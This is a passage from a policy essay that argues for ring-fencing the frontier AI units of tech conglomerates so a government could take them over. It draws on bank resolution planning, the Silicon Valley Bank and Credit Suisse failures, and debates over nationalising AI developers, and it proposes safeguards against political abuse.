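OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without belonging to a conglomerate, so a unit doesn't need a search engine to build a leading model. But both have popular products, which is a reason to keep the Gemini app inside the ring-fence, despite the arguments for leaving it with the parent, or at least to give the unit a contractual right to feedback from users who agree to share it. Integration hasn't guaranteed success either. In 2026, some of Google's engineers complained that the company was falling behind.

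A modest loss of speed could still matter. In jhallard's scenario, a model that the government obtains loses its lead within three months. If separation slowed the unit by that much, the state could take it over cleanly, but the unit would already have fallen behind its competitors. A regulator could check for a slowdown by introducing the ring-fence in stages and measuring whether each stage delayed training or reduced the quality of the unit's models.

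### Whether contracts would be enough

The Prudential Regulation Authority proposes to delete the UK's shared services rules because it thinks contracts and resolution planning now protect the services that matter. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a regulator could avoid much of the expense of separate sites and staff.

The reasoning works best when the supplier wants the contract to continue. A service company in a failing banking group usually needs its customers' fees to survive, and the Bank of England oversees the rescue. In a takeover of an AI unit, the state would control only the unit. The parent would keep its managers, lawyers and cash, and it might benefit if the unit failed, because the unit's customers and researchers could then return to the parent.

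Damages might not deter a parent whose own models compete with the unit's. Suppose the parent could delay the unit's next model by six months by repairing chips slowly, and would earn an extra $1 billion from its own models in that time. If a court later awarded the unit $200 million, the parent would still be $800 million better off. The contract could set a higher penalty, where the law allows one. But the unit would have to prove that the parent caused the delay deliberately, and the parent's engineers would have most of the evidence.

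The regulator's plan to keep the arm's-length rules partly answers this. It says the rules protect a ring-fenced bank against the acts and omissions of other group companies as well as their failure, in part by making services easier to replace. But an AI unit whose software runs only on TPUs has far fewer alternative suppliers than a bank buying payroll or data storage, and a fair price doesn't help the unit if its parent stops supplying it.

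Contracts with the parent would be enough for services that the unit could replace within weeks, such as payroll and property management. The unit should have its own administrator accounts, encryption keys, working copy of its software and enough chips to keep serving its customers, because a parent that controlled any of these could stop the unit before a court could intervene. This narrower ring-fence would cost less than separating everything. British experience is also a reason not to ban sharing completely, since the Prudential Regulation Authority has processed four modifications to its shared services rules in the past three years.

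### Plans that nobody used

Officials may prepare to take over a failing company and then do something else. After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States required large financial companies to write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without harming the wider financial system. It also gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, the power to take over a failing financial group. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) examines what happened to these preparations in March 2023.

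Silicon Valley Bank filed a plan with the FDIC in 2022 that offered several ways to sell the bank or parts of it. When depositors ran, regulators protected all deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and the Federal Reserve opened an emergency lending programme for other banks. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $20 billion. A year before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss regulator described the bank's emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement". The authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to buy it, with large public loans and a guarantee against some losses.

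Zhang's two reasons are that plans for one company can't calm a panic spreading through many, and that officials won't try an untested tool when a mistake could be disastrous. Both could apply to AI. Taking over one unit would do very little to contain the danger if several rivals were about to release equally dangerous models. And a minister who had never seen a takeover work might prefer to negotiate with the chief executive.

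Zhang suggests that regulators practise on smaller firms, where mistakes would do less harm. The threshold for the US regime could fall from $250 billion of assets to, for example, $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Practice helped the Federal Reserve, which took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes during the financial crisis but launched 13 in two months during the pandemic because its staff had earlier ones to copy. There are too few frontier AI units for regulators to practise on, so they would have to rely on regular separation drills.

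The rapid sale of Silicon Valley Bank's separate British subsidiary to HSBC in March 2023 is more encouraging. But the subsidiary was small, so the sale fits Zhang's argument that officials are more willing to act when less is at stake.

Gould (2026), in *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, also asked whether resolution plans were "used or useable". As US Comptroller of the Currency, he supervises national banks, and he has drafted such plans for private clients. He objected to making banks write the FDIC's plans for handling their failures, and said planning had made banks adopt structures that hindered their ordinary business. He would keep the plans that holding companies write, because Congress requires them and managers have a real role in a company's bankruptcy.

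Gould also cited an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that bank resolutions had cost an extra $45 billion over 15 years, and worried that planning had contributed to this cost. That link is weak. The FDIC's inspector general, whom Gould also cited, blamed shortcomings in the plans partly on a pause in the programme from 2018 to 2021 and too few staff to review them, which suggests the agency did too little planning.

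Zhang and Gould disagree about what planning does to companies that never fail. Zhang doubts that it improves their management much, since updating a plan takes little effort after a few years. Gould thinks it has changed their structure for the worse. A ring-fence would certainly change a company's structure, which makes Gould's complaint about cost more serious. But it would also give officials separate accounts, keys and staff, which are more useful than a document because they would exist even if nobody opened the takeover plan. Gould's point about authorship applies too, because a parent that opposed a takeover should not write the plan for it. The parent should list the shared systems, and the government should write and test the plan.

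### Political abuse and views on nationalisation

If a government can easily take over an AI unit, it could be tempted to use that power to punish a developer or control its models' output. According to jhallard, the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. It would probably have had more leverage if it could have appointed a manager immediately. The calculation for a ring-fence leaves out this risk because it counts damage to other businesses but not the harm a government could do with the unit.

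Writers disagree about whether state control of AI is likely, workable or desirable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in a 2024 essay that the US government would eventually run a national project to build the most advanced AI. Kalash thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies and warns that bad nationalisation "would politicize models" and protect favoured companies. He prefers a small, passive stake held in a public fund, with no power over a model's answers. He also warns that a government may become reluctant to investigate a developer it partly owns.

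Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue for nationalisation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies' models lose value within months and face free competitors, so the companies may never make lasting profits despite being useful to the public. Under their proposal, if the companies failed, public research laboratories would take over their innovation work and regulated utilities would run the data centres. Researchers would earn civil service rates, and those who objected could leave.

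Their proposal concerns failed standalone companies, so it offers little guidance on taking a unit from a profitable conglomerate. It would also separate research from compute, whereas a ring-fence would try to keep them together. jhallard's scenario, in which researchers leave, challenges the plan for staff. jhallard accepts that a determined government could find the legal means, but doubts that it would still have something valuable afterwards.

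*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should centralise advanced AI development, but proposes safeguards in case it does. Congress would create a board of technical experts with power to approve or reject major decisions, including whether to train new models. Staff would have protected ways to report dangers and disagree with their leaders. The project would also prepare for the possibility that its own members might try to seize power.

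A takeover law could adopt several of these protections. The department that wants to use the models shouldn't be the one that orders the takeover. A court should review the order within days, and the legislature should have to approve any extension. The law should forbid the government's manager from altering models to favour a party or suppress lawful opinion, and let the board and staff report violations directly to the court. If the court reviewed the order only afterwards, the government could act quickly, but it would also have a few days to copy the weights or read confidential research. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would reduce that risk but cause some delay and make leaks more likely.

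These safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that can resist the government. In a country without such institutions, a ring-fence might do more harm than good, because a government that would have struggled to run a whole conglomerate could take the AI unit and leave the popular services alone.

### Conglomerates and standalone developers

A ring-fence law would impose costs on Google but not on OpenAI or Anthropic. Google would have to pay for extra chips and duplicate staff, while its standalone rivals could spend the same amount on research. The FCC accepted a similar argument in 2007, when it declined to restore its separation rules for telephone companies.

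A threshold can also discourage growth. The Prudential Regulation Authority says its shared services rules are a material barrier to smaller banks that want to grow into ring-fenced groups. An AI developer might likewise avoid buying a large business in another industry, or a conglomerate might leave frontier research to a start-up in which it holds a minority stake.

Treating conglomerates differently from standalone developers is partly justified. Conglomerates have cash, data and pooled chips that standalone developers lack, and their other businesses are why a takeover would do so much damage. But a government might have just as much reason to take over OpenAI or Anthropic, and both rely on large cloud companies that could obstruct it. Every frontier developer should therefore have to keep a register of its weights, control its own administrator accounts, practise running without its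 main supplier's engineers, and sign compute contracts that stay in force after a takeover. Only groups with other large businesses should also have to move their AI unit into a separate company and show that their other businesses could run without it.
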